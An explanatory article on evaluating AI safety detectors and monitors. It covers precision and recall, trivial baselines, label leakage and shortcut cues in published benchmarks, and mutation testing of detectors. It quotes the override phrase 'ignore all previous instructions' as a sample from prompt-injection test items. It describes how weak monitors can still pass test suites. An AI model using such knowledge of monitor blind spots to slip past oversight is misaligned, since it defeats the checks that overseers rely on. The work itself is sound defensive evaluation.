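# Checking a safety detector's precision and recall with deliberately broken variants and adversarial label review

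## How precision and recall can be high when detection is poor

A safety detector is a program or model that examines an item, such as a text, conversation, action log or file, and either flags it as harmful or lets it pass. Some detectors are guard models, which are language models trained to sort content by a policy. Others are general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. Detectors can also be plain lists of rules or filters for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or document to hijack an AI agent). Developers measure a detector on a test suite, which consists of a set of items and a pass criterion. Each item has a label recording the verdict that someone took to be correct. The criterion is usually based on precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that the detector flags.

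OpenAI's July 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models describes a monitor that scans conversations in two steps. A fast classifier flags content related to biology or cybersecurity and escalates it to a second model, which classifies the response using a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. On a deliberately hard test set of examples that subject experts and OpenAI staff had validated, the whole system reached a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, so it missed about one in five cybersecurity cases. The card does not give precision alongside these figures.

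OpenAI kept the two-step design for its next flagship. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's leadership drew on an internal report about the safeguards when deciding that they were sufficient for a public launch. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists both models and safeguards among the things the company evaluates at each stage. In a post that same month, Anthropic warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

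### The four cells

The example used throughout is an invented test suite of 1,000 items, 200 labeled harmful and 800 labeled harmless. The detector flags 180 of the items labeled harmful and 10 of those labeled harmless. Each item falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and whether the detector flagged it.

| | Labelled harmful (200) | Labelled harmless (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags (190) | 180 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) |
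| Detector passes (810) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 790 true negatives (TN) |

A false positive is a false alarm. For example, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 set off its safety filter. A false negative is a miss, and users seldom complain about misses.

The two main measures follow from the cells:

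- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 180 / 190 = 0.947
- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 180 / 200 = 0.90

To pass in the example, a detector needs a precision of at least 0.90 and a recall of at least 0.85. This detector passes, exceeding both thresholds by some margin.

A poor detector can score high on either precision or recall alone. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety judgements on reasoning models, warns that a detector can reach high precision by flagging only the few most blatant items. It can also reach perfect recall by flagging everything. Many evaluations therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). In the example that is 360 / 390, or 0.923. F1 falls sharply when either precision or recall is low, but it doesn't show which. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares two sizes of a detector that reasons from a written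 policy, and both have an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset from 2022. They could have the same F1 even if one missed more harmful content and the other raised more false alarms.

Many detectors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. OpenAI's free moderation model returns a score for each category of harm and a yes-or-no flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually drops. The right threshold depends on which error does more harm. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi judged that Anthropic had set Fable's filters to favor avoiding misses over precision, and estimated that they fire on something like 5% of a user's ordinary queries.

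Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of items that are harmful, which is 0.20 in the example. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a guardrail with 99.73% precision and 98.37% recall on 607 items, of which 369 (61%) were violations. The guardrail raised one false alarm on the 238 harmless items. If its miss rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same in traffic where one item in 1,000 is a violation, it would catch about one violation and raise about four false alarms per 1,000 items, for a precision near 19%. The true figure could be a good deal higher or lower, because the false-alarm rate is estimated from a single false alarm. Recall does not change with prevalence in this way, provided that the harmful items are of the same kind.

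### Two ways a pass can mislead

Low prevalence in deployment is a known problem, and arithmetic can correct for it. The two faults that matter here are harder to notice because the scores look the same whether or not the faults are present.

Suppose that the builders of the example suite took the harmful items from one collection of prompt injections, and that 180 of the 200 contain the phrase "ignore all previous instructions". Ten of the harmless items, such as news reports about these attacks, contain it too. A one-line text search for the phrase would then score a precision of 0.947 and a recall of 0.90, exactly what the detector scored. The search only matches the phrase, so it would miss any attack worded differently. The detector may do much more than the search, but both would pass the suite, so a pass is no evidence that the detector recognizes harm.

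A published table that reports only recall can also hide poor detection, because a monitor that blocked every message would score 100%. OpenAI probably hasn't shipped such a monitor, since users would notice within the hour, but readers couldn't find the fault from the table.

The other fault is in the labels. If a harmful item is wrongly labelled harmless and the detector also misses it, it counts as a true negative instead of a false negative. Likewise, a harmless item that is wrongly labelled harmful and flagged by the detector counts as a true positive instead of a false positive. The effect on precision and recall depends on how many items the labels and the detector both get wrong.

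Recall can only be calculated from labels, which may be wrong, but definitions of recall tend not to mention this. *TRACE* defines it over contents that are "truly unsafe". *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) is more careful at one point, where it defines the negative class as "no annotated risk", which leaves open that an annotator missed a risk.

Labels and detector are most likely to err together when both come from similar models working from the same policy. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce violations, and an automated grader marked 685 of them as violating. The safety model that reviews images caught 598 of the 685, a recall of 87.3%, and adding the filter on prompts raised the figure to 96.1%. The grader's verdict on each image was the consensus of ten judgements, which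 guards against random errors but does little against a misreading of the policy that the grader makes every time. If the safety model shared that misreading, the affected images would be among the 2,427 that the grader did not mark, which the recall calculation leaves out. The card gives no sign that this happened, but the published recall would be the same if it had.

Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing remains inside the companies that develop the models. One team's idea of what harm looks like can then shape the detector, the choice of test items and the labels.

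Adding more items of the same kind fixes neither fault. It reduces sampling error, which is the variation in the score caused by which items happened to get into the suite. With 200 harmful items, a recall of 0.90 has a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.021, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.86 to 0.94. With 2,000 harmful items, the interval shrinks to about 0.89 to 0.91, which makes the score more convincing, but it still doesn't measure how well the detector finds harmful items. If the new items come from the same collection of attacks, nine in ten of them contain the telltale phrase, and the text search still passes. If the same grader labels them, it misreads the policy at the same rate as before.

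### Mutation testing

The first fault also occurs in software engineering, where a test suite can pass a program it should fail. Engineers check for this with mutation testing, in which they deliberately break the program, rerun the tests, and see whether any fail. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) traces the early work to the 1970s.

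Trail of Bits' *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch*, by a security firm that audits blockchain software, has a good small case. A function must accept a deposit of at least one ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and reject anything less. In Python it would read:

```
def deposit_is_enough(deposit):   # a whole number of wei
    if deposit >= ONE_ETHER:      # one ether = 10**18 wei
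        return True
    return False
```

The developer writes two tests. One checks that a deposit of 2 ether gives True, and the other checks that a deposit of 100 gwei (a ten-millionth of an ether) gives False. Together they run every line and both branches, so code coverage, the usual measure, is 100%.

A mutant is a copy of the program with one deliberate fault, and a mutation operator is the rule that produces it, such as "replace a comparison" or "change a constant". The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it; otherwise it is a survivor. The four mutants below each change the condition in the second line. They are shown first with the two tests, then with a third added that passes only if the result is True for a deposit of exactly 1 ether.

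| Mutated condition | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|
| `deposit < ONE_ETHER` | killed | killed |
| `deposit >= 2 * ONE_ETHER` | survives | killed |
| `deposit > ONE_ETHER` | survives | killed |
| `deposit > ONE_ETHER - 1` | survives | survives |

No test can kill the last mutant. Deposits come in whole wei, so "more than one ether minus one wei" means the same as "at least one ether". A mutant that behaves like the original on every possible input is called an equivalent mutant. The mutation score excludes equivalent mutants by dividing the number of killed mutants by the number that could be killed, which gives 1/3 with two tests and 3/3 with three. Trail of Bits divides by all mutants generated, which is easier to compute but would limit even a perfect suite to 3/4 here. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice someone has to inspect the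 surviving mutants.

A full score is still relative to the mutants tried. Lower the minimum to half an ether and all three tests pass.

Coverage would have been 100% even if the two original tests had checked nothing. If each test called the function and ignored the result, every line would still run, but the tests would accept any answer. Coverage measures only whether code ran, not whether a test checked the result.

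A deliberately broken variant that passes the tests can lead engineers to a real vulnerability. In an audit of the Arkis protocol, Trail of Bits disabled one line that copied a value from a user's command, and the project's tests still passed. The engineers investigated and found that the function trusted a user-supplied amount without validating it, which could have let attackers drain funds.

Panichella and Liem set out two hypotheses behind using small artificial faults to learn about real ones. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so realistic faults are small. The second is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most of the complex faults built from them. Panichella and Liem doubt that either hypothesis carries over easily to trained models, where an optimisation procedure takes the programmer's place and it is unclear what counts as a small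 fault.

Mutation testing carries over to detectors in outline. The detector takes the place of the program, and the labelled items with their pass criterion take the place of the tests. But a broken detector can pass more easily than a broken program, because a software test fails on a single wrong answer, whereas a pass criterion allows many. The detector in the example could miss ten more harmful items and still pass, with a recall of 170/200 = 0.85 and a precision of 170/180 = 0.944. If those ten were the only items on forged invoices, a mutant that missed every forged invoice would pass, even though the test set includes them.

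### Arguing against the labels

Mutation testing assumes that the expected answers are correct. That is harmless in the deposit program, since anyone can check that two ether is more than one. It is harder to judge whether a conversation about pathogens crosses a line, and Panichella and Liem point out that test data for a learned model may be an imperfect oracle, so even a perfect score would not guarantee the intended behaviour. Ordinary checking helps. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which sorts AI incidents into security categories, reports that researchers verified 323 classifications by hand and that a reviewer adjudicated 1,200 incidents to measure recall. But a reviewer who sees a plausible label and has no reason to doubt it may simply agree. In adversarial label review, one party must build the best case that the label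 is wrong, and an adjudicator, a person or panel who did not make the case, decides. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed labels that changes as a result. Adversarial label review comes from work on auditing datasets, and mutation testing comes from software engineering. The two literatures rarely cite each other, and no study appears to have used both methods on one safety detector.

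## Starting with detectors that cannot detect anything

Scoring trivial detectors, which ignore whatever makes an item harmful, takes the least work of any check and should come before mutation testing. Some of these detectors flag everything, nothing or a random selection of items, and others apply simple rules based on an item's length, position, format or vocabulary. Most take a few lines of code. If one meets the pass criterion, the suite needs fixing before anyone spends time on subtler faults.

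### Floors for precision, recall and F1

A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, p. Its F1 is therefore:

F1 = (2 × p × 1) / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.333 in the running example, where the harmful fraction p is 0.20. Its F1 is 0.667 on a suite split evenly between harmful and harmless items. It would be 0.756 on the COGNIT-Guard test set, where 61% of the items were violations, so a detector with an F1 of 0.75 there would score below one that flags everything.

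A detector that flags a share q of the items at random has, on average, a precision of p and a recall of q, so its F1 is close to 2pq / (p + q). F1 rises with q and reaches 2p / (1 + p) when q is 1, so random flagging does no better on average than flagging everything. The informative baseline for the real detector is random flagging at the same rate, 190 items in 1,000.

A detector that flags nothing has a recall of 0 and a precision of 0/0. Evaluation code has to replace 0/0 with some number, and code that uses 1 will report perfect precision. The same detector classifies 80% of the items in the example correctly, so accuracy is a poor pass criterion when harm is rare.

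| Detector (invented example) | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 200 | 800 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.333 | no |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | no |
| Flags 190 at random (average) | 38 | 152 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.195 | no |
| Word list | 174 | 12 | 0.935 | 0.87 | 0.902 | yes |
| Real detector | 180 | 10 | 0.947 | 0.90 | 0.923 | yes |

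The criterion easily rejects the detectors in the first three rows, but not the word list. A detector that flags everything would pass only if at least 90% of the items in the suite were harmful.

### A word list that passes

The text search in the earlier example relied on a single phrase that the attacks shared. Suppose instead that the harmful items share no phrase, but most contain at least one word such as "jailbreak", "bypass" or "payload". A detector that flags any item containing a word from a fixed list catches 174 of the 200 harmful items and raises 12 false alarms. Its precision is 174/186 = 0.935 and its recall is 174/200 = 0.87, so it passes.

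As with the text search, the real detector's pass is then no evidence of whether it follows the meaning of a request or only matches words. Either kind of detector would do well on attacks full of telltale words.

The 38 items that the word list gets wrong are more informative: 26 harmful items with no listed word and 12 harmless items with one. The real detector misses 20 harmful items in total, so it catches at least 6 of the 26 and perhaps all. It raises 10 false alarms in total, so it flags between 0 and 10 of the 12. A detector that catches all 26 and flags none of the 12 is not relying on the list's words. One that catches 6 and flags 10 behaves almost exactly like the list. Both would have the same precision and recall on the whole suite.

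Repairing the suite means adding harmful items that don't contain the listed words and harmless items that do. Five more such harmful items would lower the word list's recall to 174/205 = 0.849, just under the threshold, but a suite on which the word list fails by 0.001 is hardly better than one on which it passes. A better target is for the words to appear at the same rate in harmful and harmless items, which would lower the word list's precision to the prevalence of harmful items.

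The list also has to come from outside the suite. Someone who has seen the items can pick a few rare words from each harmful one, and a list long enough to cover them all this way will pass almost any suite. If there is no outside data, the usual remedy is to choose the rule using half of the items and score it on the other half.

### Shortcuts in published test sets

Researchers have found such shortcuts in real benchmarks, including their own. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for tools that audit AI agents. In one test, the detector is given an agent's task and capabilities, such as reading files or sending email, and must flag the capabilities that the task does not need. This test has 1,187 agent configurations with 6,734 capabilities, of which 43.0% are excessive. Flagging every capability gives an F1 of 0.601.

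The best rule-based scanner, which combines five sets of keyword rules, reached an F1 of 0.654, which is 0.053 above the floor (95% interval 0.030 to 0.077). The scanner therefore detects something, but a detector that ignores the task could get most of the same score. Zhao and colleagues compared seven rule-based detectors with the floor, and five scored below it. A detector with a low F1 can still be useful. One narrow rule for privilege escalation had an F1 of 0.020 because it seldom flagged anything, but 81% of its flags were right, compared with the 43% that random flagging would achieve. Comparing precision with prevalence reveals this kind of skill, which F1 obscures.

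The pooled floor also hides large differences between the six sources of configurations. Flagging everything scores an F1 of 0.154 on configurations from n8n, a workflow automation tool, where few capabilities are excessive, and 0.763 on the synthetic ones. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be impressive on the n8n configurations but worse than flagging everything on the synthetic ones. On configurations from SWE-agent, a coding agent, no method beat flagging everything, which scored 0.574, and the language-model judge scored well below that, at 0.467.

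In another source, a collection of prompt-injection tests called InjecAgent, the order of the tools revealed which ones to flag. The program that converted its 340 cases always listed the user's legitimate tool first and the attacker's tools after it. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without looking at any name or permission, made 510 correct flags and no errors. Its F1 of 1.000 beat every real method, including the language-model judge at 0.990. The same rule scored only 0.446 on another source and 0.106 on n8n, which suggests that its perfect score came from how the InjecAgent cases were assembled. Shuffling the tools in each list would have removed the cue, as Zhao and colleagues did in their synthetic configurations.

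Perfect recall can also result from how the labels were made. For three of the sources, two language models judged every capability, and the label was "excessive" only if both said so. Each model had therefore flagged every capability with that label, so its recall was 1.000 by construction, however poor its judgement. On the configurations that all three judges had assessed, the two models that produced the labels had F1 scores of 0.824 and 0.955. A third model, which had no part in the labelling, scored 0.703, and only its score is a fair measure of a judge.

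Zhao and colleagues also found that their own code had discarded five of the independent judge's answers and counted each as flagging nothing, because a capability's name did not exactly match the list. One of the five covered a server with 337 excessive capabilities, 11.7% of all those in the set. When they excluded these configurations, the judge's recall rose from 0.741 to 0.839.

Image files can leak labels as well. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audits six benchmarks of situational safety, in which a model must judge whether a request is safe in a given scene. One of them, MSSBench, pairs a question about photographing moving trains with two images, a view from above a rail yard and a view from the track. In its chat portion, the rule "the image is unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels" classifies 82.3% of the 1,200 cases correctly. The rule catches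 71.7% of the unsafe cases and clears 93.0% of the safe ones, which gives it a precision of about 0.91 and a recall of about 0.72.

Only one of seven commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the rule, scoring 88.4%. Two others were statistically level with it and four did worse. The cue arose because the benchmark's builders took the safe images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and found the unsafe ones on the web. Barrios and Barrios also checked that they had not fitted the cut-off to the test cases. They chose it using half of the data and got 640 pixels in 197 of 200 random splits, and the rule still scored 82.3% on the other half.

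The models apparently did not use image size. Barrios and Barrios selected 88 pairs with images of matching size, on which the image-size rule dropped to 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on these pairs and GPT-6.1 Sol 71.0%, close to their results on the full set. In another test, the researchers fitted every image into a square of the same size and rescored four open models. For the two that had ranked the scenes best, the chance of rating a random unsafe case above a random safe one fell by only 0.013 and 0.006. The shortcut still made the benchmark's scores hard to interpret. Even in the 88 pairs, images from the two sources may differ in style.

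Hiding part of each item is another way to build a trivial detector. In HoliSafe, another of the six benchmarks, the two cases in a pair share an image but have different requests. With the image removed, the best model still rated a random unsafe case above a random safe one 91.4% of the time, and seven of the fourteen open models did better without the image. The request is a legitimate part of the task, so this isn't a leak, but a high score on HoliSafe is weak evidence that a model understands the image. MSSBench's chat pairs are designed to have the same request in both cases, so a model given only the text can do no better than chance.

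Most of the benchmarks came through the file check well. Outside MSSBench's chat portion, no rule based on image size exceeded 58.2% accuracy.

### Scoring rules that reward random flags

Sometimes the items are sound but the scoring rule lets a trivial detector pass. The best-documented case comes from time-series anomaly detection, where a detector monitors a stream of measurements, such as pressures in a water plant, and flags moments when something is wrong. For years, many researchers scored these detectors with point adjustment, which counts every moment of a labelled anomaly as caught if the detector flags any one of them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains that they considered one alarm enough for a human operator to investigate and find the rest of the anomaly.

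In an invented example, a series has 10,000 moments, of which 1,000 are anomalous, in two stretches of 500. A detector flags 1% of all moments at random, about 10 anomalous and 90 normal ones. Its precision is 0.10, its recall 0.01 and its F1 0.018. The chance that it flags at least one moment in a given stretch is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, so it almost always hits both stretches. Point adjustment then counts all 1,000 anomalous moments as detected, but still counts only 90 false alarms. Precision rises to 1,000/1,090 = 0.917, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.957.

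The same thing happened on real benchmarks. Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best published methods, and *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on several datasets. On SWaT, recorded at a water-treatment test plant, random predictions had an adjusted F1 of 0.963, while the best of seven published methods reached 0.941. The ordinary F1 was 0.218 for the random predictions and 0.765 for that method. *Position* describes the random baseline as flagging each moment with probability 0.5, but that would cause false alarms on half of the normal moments and keep even the adjusted F1 below 0.4. The 0.963 more likely comes from random scores cut at the best threshold, which is how the paper treated the other methods. The ordinary F1 is consistent with this, since 12.2% of the moments are anomalous and flagging all of them as anomalies,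 along with every normal moment, would score 0.217.

Point adjustment is flawed because it counts successes per anomalous stretch but false alarms per time point. A safety evaluation could make the same mistake with agents' action logs. Suppose that each log has 100 steps and a detector flags 1% of steps at random. It will flag at least one step in about 63% of logs, whether they are harmful or harmless. An evaluator who measures recall per log but false alarms per step would report a recall of 0.63 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. Measured per log, the false-alarm rate is also 0.63, which shows that the detector cannot distinguish harmful logs from harmless ones.

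Several measures have replaced point adjustment. PA%K gives credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it. Sarfraz and colleagues recommend reporting ordinary F1 with a version that compares whole stretches, and including simple baselines in every comparison. The benchmark TSB-AD recommends VUS-PR, which summarizes precision and recall across thresholds with some tolerance for timing errors. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted F1, alongside ordinary F1 and a summary of PA%K.

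Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the replacement metrics with random detectors on 250 series from an archive that Wu and Keogh introduced in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020). None of the metrics failed badly with a single random run. The most lenient was affiliation-F1, which gives partial credit for flags near an anomaly. Under it, the random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score on 11% of the series. When Lyu kept the best of 41 trivial attempts, that share rose to 98%, compared with 8% under VUS-PR. Precision explains most of the difference, because a random detector's precision stays close to the prevalence of anomalies, typically 0.34% here, and repeated attempts barely raise it. The real detectors were six fairly simple methods, and a random detector would have had more trouble matching stronger ones. A random floor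 should therefore be the average of many runs, and a developer who picks the best of several training runs should say how many there were.

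## Designing broken variants of a working detector

Most suites reject a trivial detector because it has lost every ability. Real faults tend to be narrower. For example, a detector might stop reading attachments but otherwise work normally. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) describes a suite for checking the software that AI agents run on. The suite passed code that its developers believed correct and failed code that they believed broken. But it let through a version with a single edit and caught only five of ten faults that an outside reader had specified.

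To find out whether a suite would catch the loss of one ability, a tester starts from the working detector and breaks one thing.

### One fault at a time

A single-fault mutant differs from the original detector in one place. Mutants that combine several faults are harder to interpret because a pass criterion depends only on totals. The detector in the running example catches 180 of the 200 harmful items and needs 170 to pass. Suppose one fault loses 8 of the 180 and another loses a different 8. A mutant with only one of these faults has a recall of 172/200 = 0.86 and passes, but a mutant with both has a recall of 164/200 = 0.82 and fails. That failure would wrongly suggest that the suite can detect each fault on its own.

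Faults can also offset each other. Suppose that deleting a rule makes the detector miss 12 more harmful items, so recall falls to 168/200 = 0.84 and the mutant fails. If lowering the threshold as well recovers 5 of the harmful items but adds 5 false alarms, recall is 173/200 = 0.865 and precision is 173/188 = 0.920, so the mutant with both faults passes. The classical assumption that tests for simple faults also catch most complex ones is weaker for a detector, because good verdicts on some items can make up for bad verdicts on others.

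### Operators for each part of a detector

Besides a model, most detectors have code that prepares the input, combines signals and turns the result into a flag, and any of this code can fail. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that mutating an isolated model is inadequate for testing a whole self-driving system. The same holds for a detector, so the operators below cover every part.

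| Part | Mutation operator | Failure it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Read only the first 2,000 words | A length limit cuts off the end of a document |
| Input handling | Pass every item in one language | A translation service stops responding |
| Rules | Delete one rule | An edit to the list drops an entry |
| Rules | Add an exemption | A fix for one false alarm is too broad |
| Judge's instructions | Remove one policy clause | Someone shortens the prompt to cut costs |
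| Judge's instructions | Invert one policy clause | Someone misplaces a "not" |
| Model | Swap in a weaker model | The system falls back on a cheaper model |
| Model | Blank one feature, such as the sender | A new log format leaves the field empty |
| Threshold | Raise or lower it | A new model keeps the old model's threshold |
| Combination of signals | Require all signals instead of any | A programmer confuses "and" with "or" |
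| Error handling | Count an exception as harmless | The judge times out under heavy load |
| Parsing of the verdict | Accept only one exact wording | The judge adds an explanation to its answer |

The failures in the right-hand column are illustrations, not documented incidents in safety detectors, but several resemble documented failures in other software. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Ami and colleagues of tools that look for cryptography misuse in apps. One tool, CryptoGuard, could not handle apps whose code was split across several files of a certain type, and analysed only 871 of 2,515 test apps until the researchers patched it. It also flagged the outdated cipher DES when its name was written "DES" but not "des".

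Software engineers say a system "fails open" when an error leaves it in a less secure state. Hill gives the example of cosign, a tool that verifies signed statements about software. When a user checked for one type of statement and there was none, cosign could still report success if a statement of another type had a valid signature. Zhao and colleagues' code had a parsing failure, in which it discarded the judge's answers that contained inexact names.

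Three of the operators look like this in pseudocode:

```
# Combination of signals
flag = any([rule_match, model_flag, judge_flag])
# mutant: flag = all([rule_match, model_flag, judge_flag])

# Error handling
try:
    judge_flag = ask_judge(item)
except TimeoutError:
    judge_flag = True
    # mutant: judge_flag = False

# Parsing of the verdict
verdict = reply.strip().lower()
judge_flag = (verdict != "safe")
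# mutant: judge_flag = (verdict == "unsafe")
```

The first mutant misses every harmful item that only one or two of the signals catch. The second behaves differently only when the judge times out, so a test suite can't catch it without forcing a timeout. The third gives the same result as the original when the judge answers just "safe" or "unsafe", but if the judge answers "Unsafe, because the message contains a threat", the original flags the item and the mutant passes it.

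Most operators in the table cause misses, but a suite should also catch faults that cause false alarms, such as lowering the threshold or adding a rule that matches a common word. The detector in the running example could raise ten more false alarms and still pass, with a precision of 180/200 = 0.90.

General-purpose mutation tools would not produce most of these mutants. They swap operators and change constants, which will often make a detector crash or fail obviously. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) found a similar gap in the official correctness check of a benchmark for GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The check caught 91% of textbook mutations, such as swapped arithmetic operators, but it missed more of the faults that real GPU bugs tend to involve: 22.9% of those at the boundaries of the data, 27.8% of those in synchronisation and 78.6% of those in numerical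 precision.

Making one mutant for each part is only a start. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes a software layer that controls which tools an AI agent may use. Its developers disabled five mechanisms one at a time, including the one that denies requests. The original passed all 43 tests, and each mutant failed between 2 and 15. The tests caught every mutant, but the developers warned that five mutants were too few to show that the tests were adequate.

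### Rule-based and prompted detectors

Rule-based detectors are the easiest to mutate because the list of rules is the program, the output is the same on every run, and a script can delete each rule in turn. A list of 300 rules gives 300 mutants, which a computer can usually test in minutes.

The instructions of a prompted detector, such as an LLM judge, are also easy to edit, but the effect of an edit is harder to predict. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines mutation operators for an agent's prompts, tools, models and context. The prompt operators include dropping an instruction, reordering instructions and inserting irrelevant text. A well-designed agent should be robust to reordering and synonyms but sensitive to a missing instruction, so reworded prompts are more useful as controls than as mutants. If a judge fails the suite after someone replaces "dangerous" with "hazardous", the failure points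 to an unstable judge or a result close to the threshold, not a missing ability.

Removing a clause may have little effect if the model would apply the same rule without it. A judge will probably flag a death threat even if the prompt doesn't mention threats, but it is less likely to flag unlicensed financial advice unless the policy prohibits it. Inverting the clause, so that the prompt instructs the judge to allow threats, instead tests whether the suite contains enough threats for the pass criterion to detect the change.

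*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applied a similar method to systems in which several AI agents pass work to one another. One of its 14 mutation operators erased an agent's instructions. Of 47 such mutants, 37 changed the outcome or sequence of steps on at least one test in the researchers' most complete suite. Three smaller suites, which stood in for common ways of testing, caught only 27% to 38% of those 37. The smaller suites did even worse on mutants that removed a restriction on an agent's tools, catching 19% to 28%. That result is hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether removing the restriction lets the agent use the forbidden tool.

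An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times on each version and counted a mutant as caught only if at least two of its runs differed from the original's usual behaviour.

### Trained detectors

It is less obvious what to mutate in a trained detector, because faults can enter through the training data, the training program or the finished network. Research on mutating neural networks started growing quickly in 2018 with two tools, MuNN and DeepMutation, which were tried on networks for small image-recognition tasks such as reading handwritten digits. MuNN changed a finished network, for example by deleting neurons or altering weights. DeepMutation could do this too, but it could also introduce faults before training by mislabelling examples or removing a layer.

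In 2021, Panichella and Liem questioned how far these changes count as classical mutation testing. They compared training to writing tests first and then revising a program until it passes them. On this view the training data are the tests, so mislabelling them changes the tests rather than the program. Changing a trained network does alter the program, as mutation testing requires, but some of these changes are unrealistic, since no training framework would suddenly duplicate a layer. They were also unsure what counts as a small change, partly because training twice on the same data can produce noticeably different networks.

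The point about training data applies less to safety detectors, because the suite under examination is the labelled test set, which should be separate from the training data. An engineer can remove every example of extortion from the training data and retrain the detector without changing the test set. The resulting fault is plausible, since engineers could lose those examples by accident when merging datasets.

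DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, addresses realism more directly. Its 24 operators introduce faults before training, such as removing part of the training data or changing the loss function. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), the tool's developers derived the operators from 793 real faults. DeepCrime introduces one fault at a time, whereas the real faults in benchmarks can involve several. It also searches for settings that make a mutant possible but not trivial to catch, which is a sensible aim for detector mutants too. Setting a threshold so high that the detector flags nothing would only repeat the check with trivial detectors.

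Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested whether such mutants resemble real faults. They collected 86 real faults with their fixes, made mutants of the fixed versions, and trained each version five times. For every test input they calculated a killing probability, the share of the five training runs in which the original classified the input correctly and the faulty version did not. They then compared the killing probabilities of a mutant, m(t), with those of the real fault, f(t), over all test inputs t:

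- coupling strength = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ m(t)
- behavioural similarity = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ max(m(t), f(t))

Coupling strength is high if the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Behavioural similarity also requires the inputs that expose the real fault to expose the mutant. Suppose three inputs have killing probabilities of 1.0, 0.4 and 0 for the mutant and 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0 for the real fault. The sum of the minimums is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.2. Coupling strength is 1.2/1.4 = 0.86, but behavioural similarity is only 1.2/2.4 = 0.50, because the third input always exposes the real fault but never exposes the mutant.

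Mutants made before training were more realistic by both measures. They had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64, with ties counted in their favour. A statistical test on the paired medians also showed a clear advantage. But their resemblance to real faults was limited. The best operators had a median coupling strength of about 0.60, and the median similarity for operators applied before training ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. A test set that catches these mutants may therefore still miss many of the inputs on which a real fault causes failures.

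Resemblance was weakest for the 19 faults caused by poor training data, such as missing values and duplicates. That matters for safety detectors, which can also have faults caused by their training data. The 86 faults came from classifiers with 3 to 29 layers, so the results may not apply to guard models built on large language models.

Speed is the main argument for changing networks after training rather than before. Earlier studies that Ahmed and colleagues cite found this about 60 to 150 times faster, since every mutant made before training needs its own training run. Ahmed and colleagues recommend making a limited number of mutants before training and adding faster ones that alter the weights or neurons of a trained network. For a guard model, each mutant made before training could leave out one category of harm or one language from the fine-tuning data, since these are the faults its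 developers most need the suite to catch.

Repeated training separates the effect of a fault from random variation, but it does not show how large a fault a competent team would make, so the objection about small changes remains unanswered.

### Equivalent and redundant mutants

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original detector, so no test suite can catch it. For example, if one rule matches "ignore all previous instructions" and another matches "previous instructions", deleting the first doesn't change what the detector flags. The parsing mutant in the pseudocode is also equivalent if the judge's software restricts its answers to exactly "safe" or "unsafe".

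A mutant is not equivalent just because the suite has no item that exposes it. For example, a mutant that reads only the first 2,000 words of each item matches the original detector on a suite of short messages, but differs from it in deployment if users submit long documents. That mutant counts as a survivor, and excluding it would hide the gap in the suite that the test was meant to find. It would be equivalent only if another component rejected every item of more than 2,000 words before the detector received it.

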